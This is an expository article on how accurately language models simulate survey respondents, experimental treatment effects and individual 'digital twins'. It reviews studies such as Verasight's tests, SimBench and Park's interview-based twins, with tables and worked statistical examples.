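Verasight's published tables show errors on individual questions that the averages obscure. Asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market, 43% of people said "somewhat important" and the rest chose among four other answers. Every simulated respondent said "somewhat important". Asked how often they unplug from their devices for at least an hour, 41% of people chose "daily" or "never", but no simulated respondents did. Of the simulated respondents, 53% chose "a few times per month", compared with 11% of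 people. An even split across the five substantive answers would have been much closer to the human responses.

Morris and Leff plotted the simulated share of each option against the real share and got a slope of 0.82, where a perfect simulation would give 1. They conclude that the model falls back on more even distributions when it is unsure. But a model that is too confident in the wrong option can also produce a slope below 1. On the unplugging question, the slope over all seven listed options is 0.46, even though the simulated answers are far more concentrated than the real ones. The slope therefore can't show that the model's distributions are too even, and on the two questions above they are too concentrated.

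The same lack of variety can exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 55% of renters and 45% of homeowners favour a policy. A model that gives every simulated person the most common answer in their group reports 100% and 0%, so a gap of 10 points becomes a gap of 100. If the true shares are 65% and 55%, the model reports 100% for both and the gap vanishes. The question about degrees is an example of the second kind, because GPT-5.2 gave the same answer for every age, income, party and race. A question about access to health care is close to the first:

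| Household income | People who found care always or usually easy to get | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 73% | 0% |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 77% | 35% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 85% | 88% |
| Over $150,000 | 84% | 96% |

The model correctly predicted that richer Americans find care easier to get, but it exaggerated the gap between the top and bottom income groups from 11 points to 96. On other questions it got the direction of the difference wrong. According to Verasight's tables, 31% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans say they rarely unplug, while the simulated figures were 7% and 47%. The simulated figures seem to reflect a stereotype of who cares about wellbeing.

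This mechanism could also explain Pew's finding that the twins exaggerated group differences, though exaggeration isn't the only possible pattern. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, tested approaches popular in the industry and found that the simulated party groups drifted towards an even split. Users can correct for exaggeration only after finding out whether a particular system exaggerates.

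Like Pew, Verasight found larger errors for particular groups. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the first of Verasight's reports, in which the error on disapproval of Donald Trump reached 15 points for Black respondents, compared with about 8 points for the average group. In a 2026 Pew Research Center interview, Courtney Kennedy, who directs its work on methods, lists stereotyping, weaker simulation of Republican viewpoints and understated disagreement among the faults of silicon samples.

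Some of the measured error for small groups comes from sampling error in the human survey. If 180 of the 1,500 respondents in Verasight's first poll were Black, the survey result for that group has a margin of error of about 7 points, so sampling error probably doesn't fully explain a 15-point error. For a group of 20 people, the margin is 22 points, so the errors of up to 30 points Verasight reports for its smallest groups are much weaker evidence against the model.

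### Asking for the percentages

Pew and Verasight both used emulation, in which the model answers as one person at a time. Neither used estimation, in which the model gives the percentage of people who would choose each answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods on the same questions with the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

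The human reference answers came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 US adults. This sample was large enough to divide into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. Combining these groups with 84 policy questions gave 1,680 question-group pairs. For emulation, the model answered each pair 20 times as a member of the group, giving its reasons first. For estimation, it was asked once per pair for the whole distribution of the group's answers.

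Estimation came closer than emulation to the group's average answer in 73% of the pairs and to the full distribution in 77%. It reduced the error in the average answer by about a tenth of the width of the answer scale. The methods differed most in spread, with the standard deviation too low by 0.423 on average for emulated answers and too high by 0.042 for estimated distributions. Gong and colleagues also found that estimation's errors varied more consistently with the topic and the group, so a user could partly anticipate them before sending a request.

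Some of estimation's lead might come from the small sample of 20 answers. With a sample that size, even a perfect emulator would miss the true split on an evenly divided yes-or-no question by almost 9 percentage points on average. But sampling only 20 answers lowers the standard deviation by just 2 or 3%, which can't explain a loss of spread this large.

Other studies that hold the questions fixed have found similar results. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a test by Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online surveys and so has an interest similar to Verasight's. Its researchers surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer matters. Asking the model to answer as demographic personas produced three times as much error in the distribution as asking it for the aggregate. The comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues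 found a difference in the same direction for assistants.

The elicitation method probably accounts for a large part of the difference between the bleak and the more encouraging results, but it can't account for all of it. Verasight treated every single-answer question the same way, and the errors still ranged from 2.5 to 33 points. Gong and colleagues also had an easier task, because all their questions were about policy and the prompt stated the group's ideology. Verasight's 14.5 points is a fair measure of emulated respondents, which many companies use, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 would have estimated the same percentages.

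Estimation returns only percentages, without individual records. A researcher who wants to compare renters with homeowners therefore has to ask about each group separately, and can't look for patterns that nobody thought to ask about.

### SimBench

Most of these studies tested one or a few models. SimBench, by Hu and colleagues, tests 45 models on the same questions from 20 data sets. One part has 7,167 questions answered by a broad population, such as US-based online workers. The other has 6,343 cases about a specific group, such as people aged 30 to 49. Participants come from more than 130 countries, although all the questions are in English.

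An even split over the options would score 0, and a perfect match 100.

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Assistant | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Assistant | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Assistant | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Assistant | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Assistant | 27.6 |
| OLMo-2 32B | Base | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Base | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Assistant | −12.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Assistant | −21.4 |

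The best model closed about two fifths of the gap between an even split and the human answers. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which means they were less accurate than assuming that every option was equally popular. On the broad populations, a score of 40.8 corresponds to a total variation distance of roughly 0.2. That is less than half the distance in Verasight's test, even though Verasight used a much newer model, which again suggests that the method matters. The comparison is rough because the questions also differ.

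Models were best at predicting answers to ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes. They were worse at predicting choices, such as which of two gambles people would take or whom they would save in a moral dilemma. On Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and the funniness of jokes, even the best models often did worse than a guess that answers were evenly split. Hu and colleagues suspect that training assistants to be agreeable and responsible makes it harder for them to simulate people who are neither. GPT-4.1 is a partial exception, scoring 61.9 for simulating answers on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism.

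All five leading models that Hu and colleagues examined scored lower, by between 1.3 and 4.6 points, when asked about a specific group. Scores fell by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 5 for political groups, but only a little over 1 for men and women. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Hu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups differ, but they still fit Pew's finding about Republicans.

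Scores rose roughly log-linearly with model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of points. The gains may shrink faster than this trend implies. Among the Qwen2.5 assistants, going from 3 to 32 billion parameters added 36 points. Going from 32 to 72 billion added 4, compared with the 12 that a log-linear trend would have added.

Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens, while o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Prompts to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, step-by-step reasoning with GPT-5 and additional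 data on each respondent also did not reliably improve accuracy.

All of SimBench's models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones might score higher, because across eight models the SimBench score correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with competition mathematics. If simulation draws mainly on broad knowledge, it should improve as models learn more about the world. However, Morris and colleagues found that newer models did not reduce the error of simulated respondents, and neither did combining several models or adding live news. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as expected if nearly all of it is systematic. Those tests used emulation, so they don't show how much the newest models have improved at estimating percentages.

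### Why tuning helps on some questions and hurts on others

No base model in SimBench scored above 15.9, and at the larger sizes assistants consistently beat the base models they came from. Post-training can't be credited with the whole difference, because Hu and colleagues tested the two kinds of model differently. They read token probabilities from the base models but asked the assistants for written percentages, since they believed these methods worked best for each kind of model.

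When Grief-Albert and colleagues compared two models, the assistant's lead over the base model was more than twice as large when the assistant estimated and the base model emulated as when both estimated. This suggests how much using different methods for the two models could matter, though the ratio could be quite different in SimBench.

The gain from tuning varied with how divided people were on a question. Hu and colleagues measured this division by normalised entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i / log k, where p_i is the share choosing option i and k is the number of options. It is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when people split evenly. In 13 pairs of base and tuned models, the gain fell almost in a straight line as entropy rose (r = −0.94). Tuning brought a gain of up to 40 points where people agreed, made no difference at an entropy of about 0.8 (a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question),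 and did harm above that.

For example, suppose a base model correctly identifies the more popular answer but always predicts a 60/40 split, while its tuned version always predicts 85/15.

| People's answers | Base model's error (60/40) | Tuned model's error (85/15) | Even split's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 55/45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The tuned model wins easily on the first question and loses by as much on the second.

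Tuned models become more confident because of the reward they train on. The standard form of this training maximizes reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The optimal result gives each reply x a probability proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where p(x) is the reply's original probability, r(x) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two replies start at 55% and 45% and the first has a reward 3β higher, its probability rises to 96%. A mild preference among raters can therefore nearly eliminate the less popular reply.

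In a statistical breakdown by Hu and colleagues, this loss of spread lowered tuned models' scores by 1.7 points on average. Tuning also directly raised scores by 6.5 points, which they attribute to better understanding of instructions. If that is right, a developer might be able to keep this gain without losing spread. Centaur, which was trained on records of human choices, offers some evidence for this. It did better than an ordinary assistant built on the same Llama model on questions that divided people, but its overall score was lower (8.5 against 16.6).

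However, the example suggests that the base models may have succeeded without any information about how people disagree. On the divided question, the base model did exactly as well as an even split. A model that spreads its probability widely because it has no information about people's opinions will score well whenever people are divided. Base models would have to beat an even split on those questions to show that they have some information about disagreement.

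The account of reward training also applies most directly to the probabilities of a model's replies, whereas the assistants in SimBench wrote percentages. A model could be certain to write "55% and 45%" and still be right about how people's answers divide. When Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a tuned model, estimate distributions, its estimates were slightly too wide. Narrowing is well established for emulated respondents but less clear for written percentages.

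### Leaked polls and flawed surveys

Survey results are public, so a model may have been trained on them. The Cooperative Election Study data came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October of that year. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training data included results broken down by group, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trained the model on.

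The pattern of errors doesn't show whether models have seen poll results in their training data or can work them out. Several tests found that models were more accurate on much-polled questions, as they would be if results had leaked. THESEUS, one of the simulations that Morris and colleagues tested, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval rating but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. But much-polled questions also tend to divide people along party lines, which makes the results easier to predict without having seen them.

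A question that is both partisan and new can distinguish between the two explanations, and the "Trump Land" question is close to meeting both conditions. The park is hypothetical, so there was presumably no poll to memorise, yet GPT-5.2's estimate was off by only 3.8 points. The model seems to have inferred the answer from training data about Trump's supporters. However, a single question is weak evidence, and this kind of inference may fail for a new issue on which the parties have not taken sides.

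The human reference answers have errors too. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of sampling error of 1.6 points for an August 2026 survey of 5,166 respondents. That margin covers only random variation in who was sampled. The response rate was 3%, counting everybody who declined to join the panel or dropped out of it. If 60% of people who respond support a policy and only 55% of the others do, the survey is off by almost 5 points, three times the stated margin, and a model that correctly predicted about 55% would be marked wrong. Weighting by traits such as age and education removes only the part of that gap that those traits explain.

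Cheaper polls, which let anyone sign up, also suffer from bots and from people who answer carelessly or pretend to be someone else for the payment. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, says these fake respondents particularly distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults. Those distortions could make a simulation of either group look more or less accurate than it is.

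Removing fake respondents can make a poll less accurate. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of removing them from a survey taken just after the 2024 election. All three modestly increased an existing overestimate of Democratic support. Bogus respondents tend to claim that they voted for the winner, in this case Trump, so their false answers had partly offset the overestimate. If a model is scored against the uncorrected poll, reproducing both errors improves its score.

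*AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports one of the more favourable results. In research led from the London School of Economics and New York University, one synthetic platform closely matched human panels. The researchers compared it with seven online sampling services, using 7,755 British participants. The close match shows that the platform could replace such panels for some purposes, but it is weaker evidence that the platform reflects the views of the British public, particularly if the model learned from polls that recruited people in the same way.

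Researchers can check synthetic data against election results instead of a survey. In 14 US Senate races in 2026, synthetic data missed the margin by 8.3 points and polling averages missed it by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* But an election also tests how well the forecaster predicted who would vote. Dimock considers this much harder to measure than opinions, because people are bad at predicting whether they will vote. Most survey questions have no such outcome, so only a better survey can show whether the model or the original survey was wrong.

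## Re-running social science experiments on a model

A survey measures what people think, while an experiment measures how much a message, price or label changes what they think or do. A model that predicts survey answers badly may still predict experimental results well, because those results depend only on the difference between two sets of answers.

Re-running an experiment on a model takes four steps:

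1. Researchers write descriptions of people who resemble the original participants, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree.
2. They show each simulated person one version of the material. In an experiment on a carbon tax, some would read an argument for the tax (the treatment) and the rest would read something unrelated (the control).
3. They ask the question that the real participants answered, for instance how strongly the person supports the tax from 0 to 100, and average the answers to each version.
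4. They subtract the control average from the treatment average. If simulated support is 58 with the argument and 52 without it, the predicted treatment effect is 6 points.

The real experiment measures the actual effect, which might be 3 points. With enough experiments, researchers can see whether the treatments with the largest predicted effects also had the largest actual effects.

### Seventy survey experiments

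Much of the evidence that this works comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, covering 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. All 70 were preregistered, meaning the experimenters filed their plans before collecting data, so the collection is less likely to consist of the striking results that journals prefer.

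GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses about each effect. Pooled forecasts are hard to match because averaging removes much of the random error in individual guesses. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on an earlier version of the archive and described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters. The published version claims only similar accuracy.

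GPT-4 might have read about some of these experiments during training, so Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed the studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. The correlation remained high (0.90 in the working paper), which is hard to explain if the model was recalling results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well. But most of the unpublished studies probably covered familiar subjects, so the test doesn't show how GPT-4 would do on a topic people have hardly discussed.

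Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the study, notes that it was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. Pew's digital twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans, but Pew was measuring people's opinions rather than how a message changed them.

An earlier comparison with experts had a similar result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked 119 experts and two models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. All the effects came from one research project, so this result is weaker evidence about other subjects than the archive of 70 is.

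### Effects that come out too large

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in the archive, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. Correlation doesn't measure this error because it ignores scale. If four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is perfect, but the predictions are off by 2.5 points on average, the same error as predicting no effect for every message.

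An experimenter could safely use those predictions to choose which message to test, but not to decide how many people to recruit, because the sample needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size. An experimenter who planned for an effect twice as large as the real one would recruit a quarter of the people needed. A study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have about a 29% chance.

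Models exaggerate effects by varying amounts, so users can't correct every prediction by dividing by the same number. When Park and colleagues simulated five experiments with digital twins built from interviews, the median standardised effect was 3.3 times the human one. A standardised effect is the difference between conditions divided by the spread of answers within them, so it also grows when simulated people are too alike. In Park's data, the missing spread accounted for about a third of the inflation, and overly large differences between conditions accounted for the rest. One plausible reason for these large differences is that a model processes every word of a message that a paid survey participant would skim.

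The size of the model matters too. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, re-ran an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a credibility label from an AI system. By their measure, the label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's. For Llama 3.2, a model with only 3 billion parameters, the figure was 17%. The label shifted every model's ratings in the same direction as people's. This is a single experiment, but it shows that a newer model does not necessarily exaggerate the effect.

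Too little spread in simulated answers also produces significant effects where people show none. Suppose each condition has 200 respondents and the averages differ by 1 point. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they might among people, the difference is half a standard error, which is not significant. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same difference is two standard errors and passes the usual significance test.

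A popular way to score simulations is to count how many published findings they reproduce. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, re-ran 156 psychology and management experiments on three models and reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects. But where the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one 68 to 83% of the time. A simulator that confirmed every hypothesis would score perfectly on experiments that had all found the predicted effect, so the first figure means little without the second. The models also did worse on studies of race, gender and ethics.

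Interactions are harder to reproduce because the model must predict when a treatment works, for example that a message persuades young people but not old ones. Cui and colleagues reproduced 46 to 63% of them. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports a wider gap in experiments on media effects, with 76% of main effects reproduced (84 of 111) but only 27% of interactions. Interactions often fail to replicate in people too, so some of these failures may be due to faults in the original studies.

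Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, avoid part of that problem by comparing models with Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies on new participants. In their pilot, simulated people with varied personas matched the repeated study's direction and significance in 37.5% of cases, compared with 7.7% without personas. Among findings that had replicated in people, the match rate with personas was still only 55.6%. The percentages suggest that the pilot covered about 16 studies, too few to outweigh Cui's 156, but the results are a warning that a model that reproduces the published literature may be reproducing its mistakes.

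### Choosing among similar treatments

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments at once, such as different vaccination reminders, and compares their effects on the same outcome. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Megastudies are harder to predict partly because their treatments resemble one another. In a mixed archive, a model can score well by predicting that opinions on an obscure regulation move more easily than opinions on abortion. In a megastudy, all the treatments target the same outcome, and specialists have usually designed each one to work. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation between forecast and result will be about 0.89. If the true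 effects have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the forecaster's errors are the same size. Some megastudies also measure behavior, which depends on more than the words people read.

The lower figure is the one that matters to a campaign or health agency choosing among several drafts of a message. Hullman and colleagues discuss proposals to use models only to rank treatments, because their estimates of effect size are unreliable, and warn that the ranking will be coarser than it looks. A model may be able to separate the top third of treatments from the bottom third but not pick the best one. Only comparison with human results can show how coarse the ranking is in a given field.

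Still, a rough ranking is enough for some of the uses that Ashokkumar and colleagues assessed, including pilot testing and finding published effects to re-examine. It is also enough for some misuse. The same researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set.

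### Why errors can cancel

The previous section described models that miss the share of people holding an opinion by 15 points or more. Such a model can predict treatment effects well if it makes the same mistake in both conditions. Let e₀ be its error in the control average and e₁ its error in the treatment average. Then

predicted effect = true effect + (e₁ − e₀)

If an argument raises real support for a carbon tax from 40% to 44% and simulated support from 55% to 59%, the model overestimates support by 15 points but predicts the argument's effect exactly. Some of the error should cancel when the two conditions are compared, because the simulated people, the question and the answer scale are the same in both. A model that overestimates Americans' support for carbon taxes will probably do so with or without the argument.

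The errors in the two conditions have to cancel almost completely for the estimated effect to be useful, because many messages move opinion by only a few points. If the errors in each condition have a standard deviation of s across experiments and a correlation of ρ between conditions, the error in the effect has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − ρ)). When s is 10 points, this is 4.5 points at a correlation of 0.9, which would obscure a typical effect, and 1.4 points at a correlation of 0.99.

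Social scientists have relied on this kind of cancellation for years. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare simulated people to a convenience sample, such as workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. These workers don't represent the public, but experiments on them often give similar treatment effects to experiments on representative samples. Unlike the workers, a model may also fail to react to the treatment as people would.

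Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on three foreign-policy experiments, including one on whether people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. The model matched the human result in all three when participants decided alone. When participants deliberated in groups, the simulated effect went in the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human results were published in 2022, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

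*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gives clearer evidence that models can match people on effects without matching them on levels. It re-ran nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models mostly reproduced the effects, including people's tendency to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, but the spread and shape of their answers often differed greatly from those of the human participants.

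### When changing the treatment changes the person

In a human experiment, random assignment ensures that the people in each condition are alike on average. A simulated person is defined only by the prompt, so the model fills in any details the prompt leaves out, and those details may differ between conditions.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal amount. Among about 1,000 real participants, fewer people wanted to buy as the price rose. GPT-4o-mini's simulated purchases first rose with price and then fell. Gui and Toubia found the reason by asking the model to fill in missing details. At a higher price, it assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that rival products cost more too. Those assumptions are sensible in a real shop, where prices tend to rise together,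 but they confound an experiment meant to change only one price.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes the resulting bias mathematically. In a test of a leaflet that encourages vaccination, for example, a model might simulate somebody already waiting at a clinic when the prompt mentions the leaflet, and somebody at home when it doesn't.

| | With leaflet | Without leaflet |
|---|---|---|
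| Person at a clinic | 70% | 66% |
| Person at home | 44% | 40% |

Suppose a leaflet raises the chance of vaccination by 4 percentage points, both for someone visiting a clinic and for someone at home. If the simulation compares a clinic visitor who has the leaflet with a person at home who doesn't, it might show an effect of 30 points. The other 26 points come from the difference between the two people. In another case, that difference could go the other way and hide a real effect.

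Gui and Toubia found that longer descriptions of the simulated people helped but did not solve the problem. Describing the rival products as well has a drawback, since it makes the model weigh details that a real shopper might ignore. Telling the model that the price had been varied on purpose worked better, and improved predictions for every model they tried. This would be bad practice with human participants, because people who know the hypothesis may try to confirm it.

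### What people say and what they do

A developer who can't check a model's predicted effects might instead check whether its individual answers are realistic, and hope that this means the predicted effects are accurate. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether that inference holds on a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They compared three small models with ordinary regressions fitted to human data.

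The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. Their estimates of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error of just over 4. Some of the error in both comes from noise in the human results, since the average country had only about 80 people per condition. Across countries, the correlation between the error on individual answers and the error on treatment effects was 0.10.

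When Li and Ji tried to make the simulation more realistic by adding six similar participants' real answers to each prompt, predictions of individuals' answers improved, but estimates of the effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The largest errors concerned behaviour, which the experiment measured by how many trees participants got planted by working through a task. The correlation between believing in climate change and this measure was only 0.11 among people, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. The model seems to have answered as if people act on their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote the messages to argue the opposite, its predictions for beliefs moved in the expected direction, but its predictions for behaviour changed in no consistent direction.

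Models were even worse at predicting real decisions outside a survey. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) covers two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. Models given no pilot data from these trials mispredicted vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. These errors did not cancel, and the predicted effects were erratic in both sign and size. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o also did badly at a task in which participants wrote and edited text. It did not reproduce the participants' biases and showed some of its own.

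### Asking for the effect itself

A model can also forecast an experiment's outcome directly, without simulating participants, just as it can estimate survey percentages without answering as individual personas. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, and *The AI interviewer* reports its accuracy as about 78%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would be to predict the most common outcome every time.

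*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used much newer models and stronger baselines. The models read the plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and forecast each effect without internet access. Every result came out after the training cut-off of the model forecasting it. The sample contained 1,459 effects from 36 papers, of which 862 from 21 papers were recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra.

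Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. For a yes-or-no outcome on which people split evenly, that is less than 3 percentage points. Because most effects are small, comparing Astra's error with that of simple baselines is more informative than the error alone. Astra's mean squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero, and 39% lower than that of predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt did not compare the models with human forecasters on the same effects.

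The forecasts showed little of the earlier exaggeration. A line fitted through the forecasts and results had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models, whereas a model that doubled every effect would have a slope of 0.5. The improvement may come from better models or from the method. A model that forecasts an effect directly can use information about how small such effects usually are, while a simulated participant reacting to one message cannot. Testing both methods on the same experiments with the same model would separate the two explanations.

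The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Each gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75 to 83% of the time, and results with wider ranges were harder to predict. An experimenter could therefore spend money on the trials for which the model gives the widest ranges.

These scores may overstate accuracy, because the sample favours studies with detailed plans. Vivalt's procedure generated 14,103 questions from the plans but excluded most of them, because no reported result matched closely enough or the result could not be put on a common scale. Studies with longer plans were generally easier to forecast. A company or ministry with only a rough idea for a policy would give the model much less information.

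## Predicting the answers of a particular person

A simulation can match a group's average answer even when it mispredicts individual members. If a model predicts Ann's answer for Bob and Bob's answer for Ann, the average stays the same. Such swaps count as errors for a digital twin, because it has to match the person it simulates.

Researchers usually make a twin without any training. They put a person's interview transcript or several hundred of their survey answers in the prompt, tell the model to answer as that person would, and test it on held-out questions. In careful studies, they also ask the person the same questions again a couple of weeks later to estimate the noise ceiling.

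### Two-hour interviews

The most encouraging results come from Park and colleagues, who used an AI to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The AI followed the script of an existing sociological project and generated its own follow-up questions. Participants described their childhood, work, health, finances and politics in about 6,500 words on average. They then completed the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money.

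The researchers dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because they nearly repeated questions from the interview. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered the other 150 in the role of each participant.

| Information in the prompt | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
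| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| *The person, two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

Giving everybody the most common answer would have matched 59.3%, so almost all the success in predicting individuals came from the interviews and survey answers. Some of that success was simple retrieval. The average transcript stated the answer to about 10% of the questions and implied it for another 31%. For example, somebody who has been on disability benefits for 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work. But on questions the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, the interview twins did 5 points better than the demographic ones. Much shorter interviews might be enough, because deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

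The first version of this study is the source of a widely quoted figure of 85%, which is easy to mistake for the share of answers the twins got right. It is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right / share the person repeats on retest

If a person repeats 80 answers out of 100 and the twin gets 68 right, the normalised accuracy is 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains this normalisation. Always giving the most common answer would score about 75% on this scale. The paper puts demographic twins at about 70% and concludes that the interview adds roughly 15 points. That comparison overstates the benefit of the interview, because demographic twins built on GPT-4o, the older model, did worse than always giving the most common answer. With Opus 5.5, interview twins have a normalised accuracy of 88% and demographic twins 77%, a difference of 11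 points.

### Nineteen new studies at Columbia

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) found that personal data helped much less. The study used the Twin-2K-500 panel, whose members had already spent almost two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Between them, 1,784 members took part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, acting as each person's digital twin.

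| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *Random answers* | *0.629* | *0.001* |

Accuracy here is the lenient score based on the average error, which gives a near miss most of the credit. The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the demographic facts alone, and improved it by only 0.014 over a prompt with no personal information. The correlation, which measures how well the twins predicted who would give higher answers than others, rose more. But it was still only 0.197, which means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

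### How accuracy can be high when correlation is low

Suppose five people rate a product from 1 to 7, and two different models simulate them.

| Person | Real answer | Model A's twin | Model B's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Eve | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Accuracy** | | **0.87** | **0.67** |
| **Correlation** | | **0** | **1** |

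Model A is accurate because most people answer close to 5 and so do its twins, but the twins' answers don't show who likes the product more. Model B ranks everyone perfectly, but its answers are always 2 points too low, so its accuracy is slightly worse than the average for random guessing (0.68). Model B is therefore more useful to a company that wants to find its keenest customers, and model A to one that wants to know how much its customers like the product.

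The same thing happens in real data for one of the Columbia outcomes, how much people felt a lack of control. Adding the 500 answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

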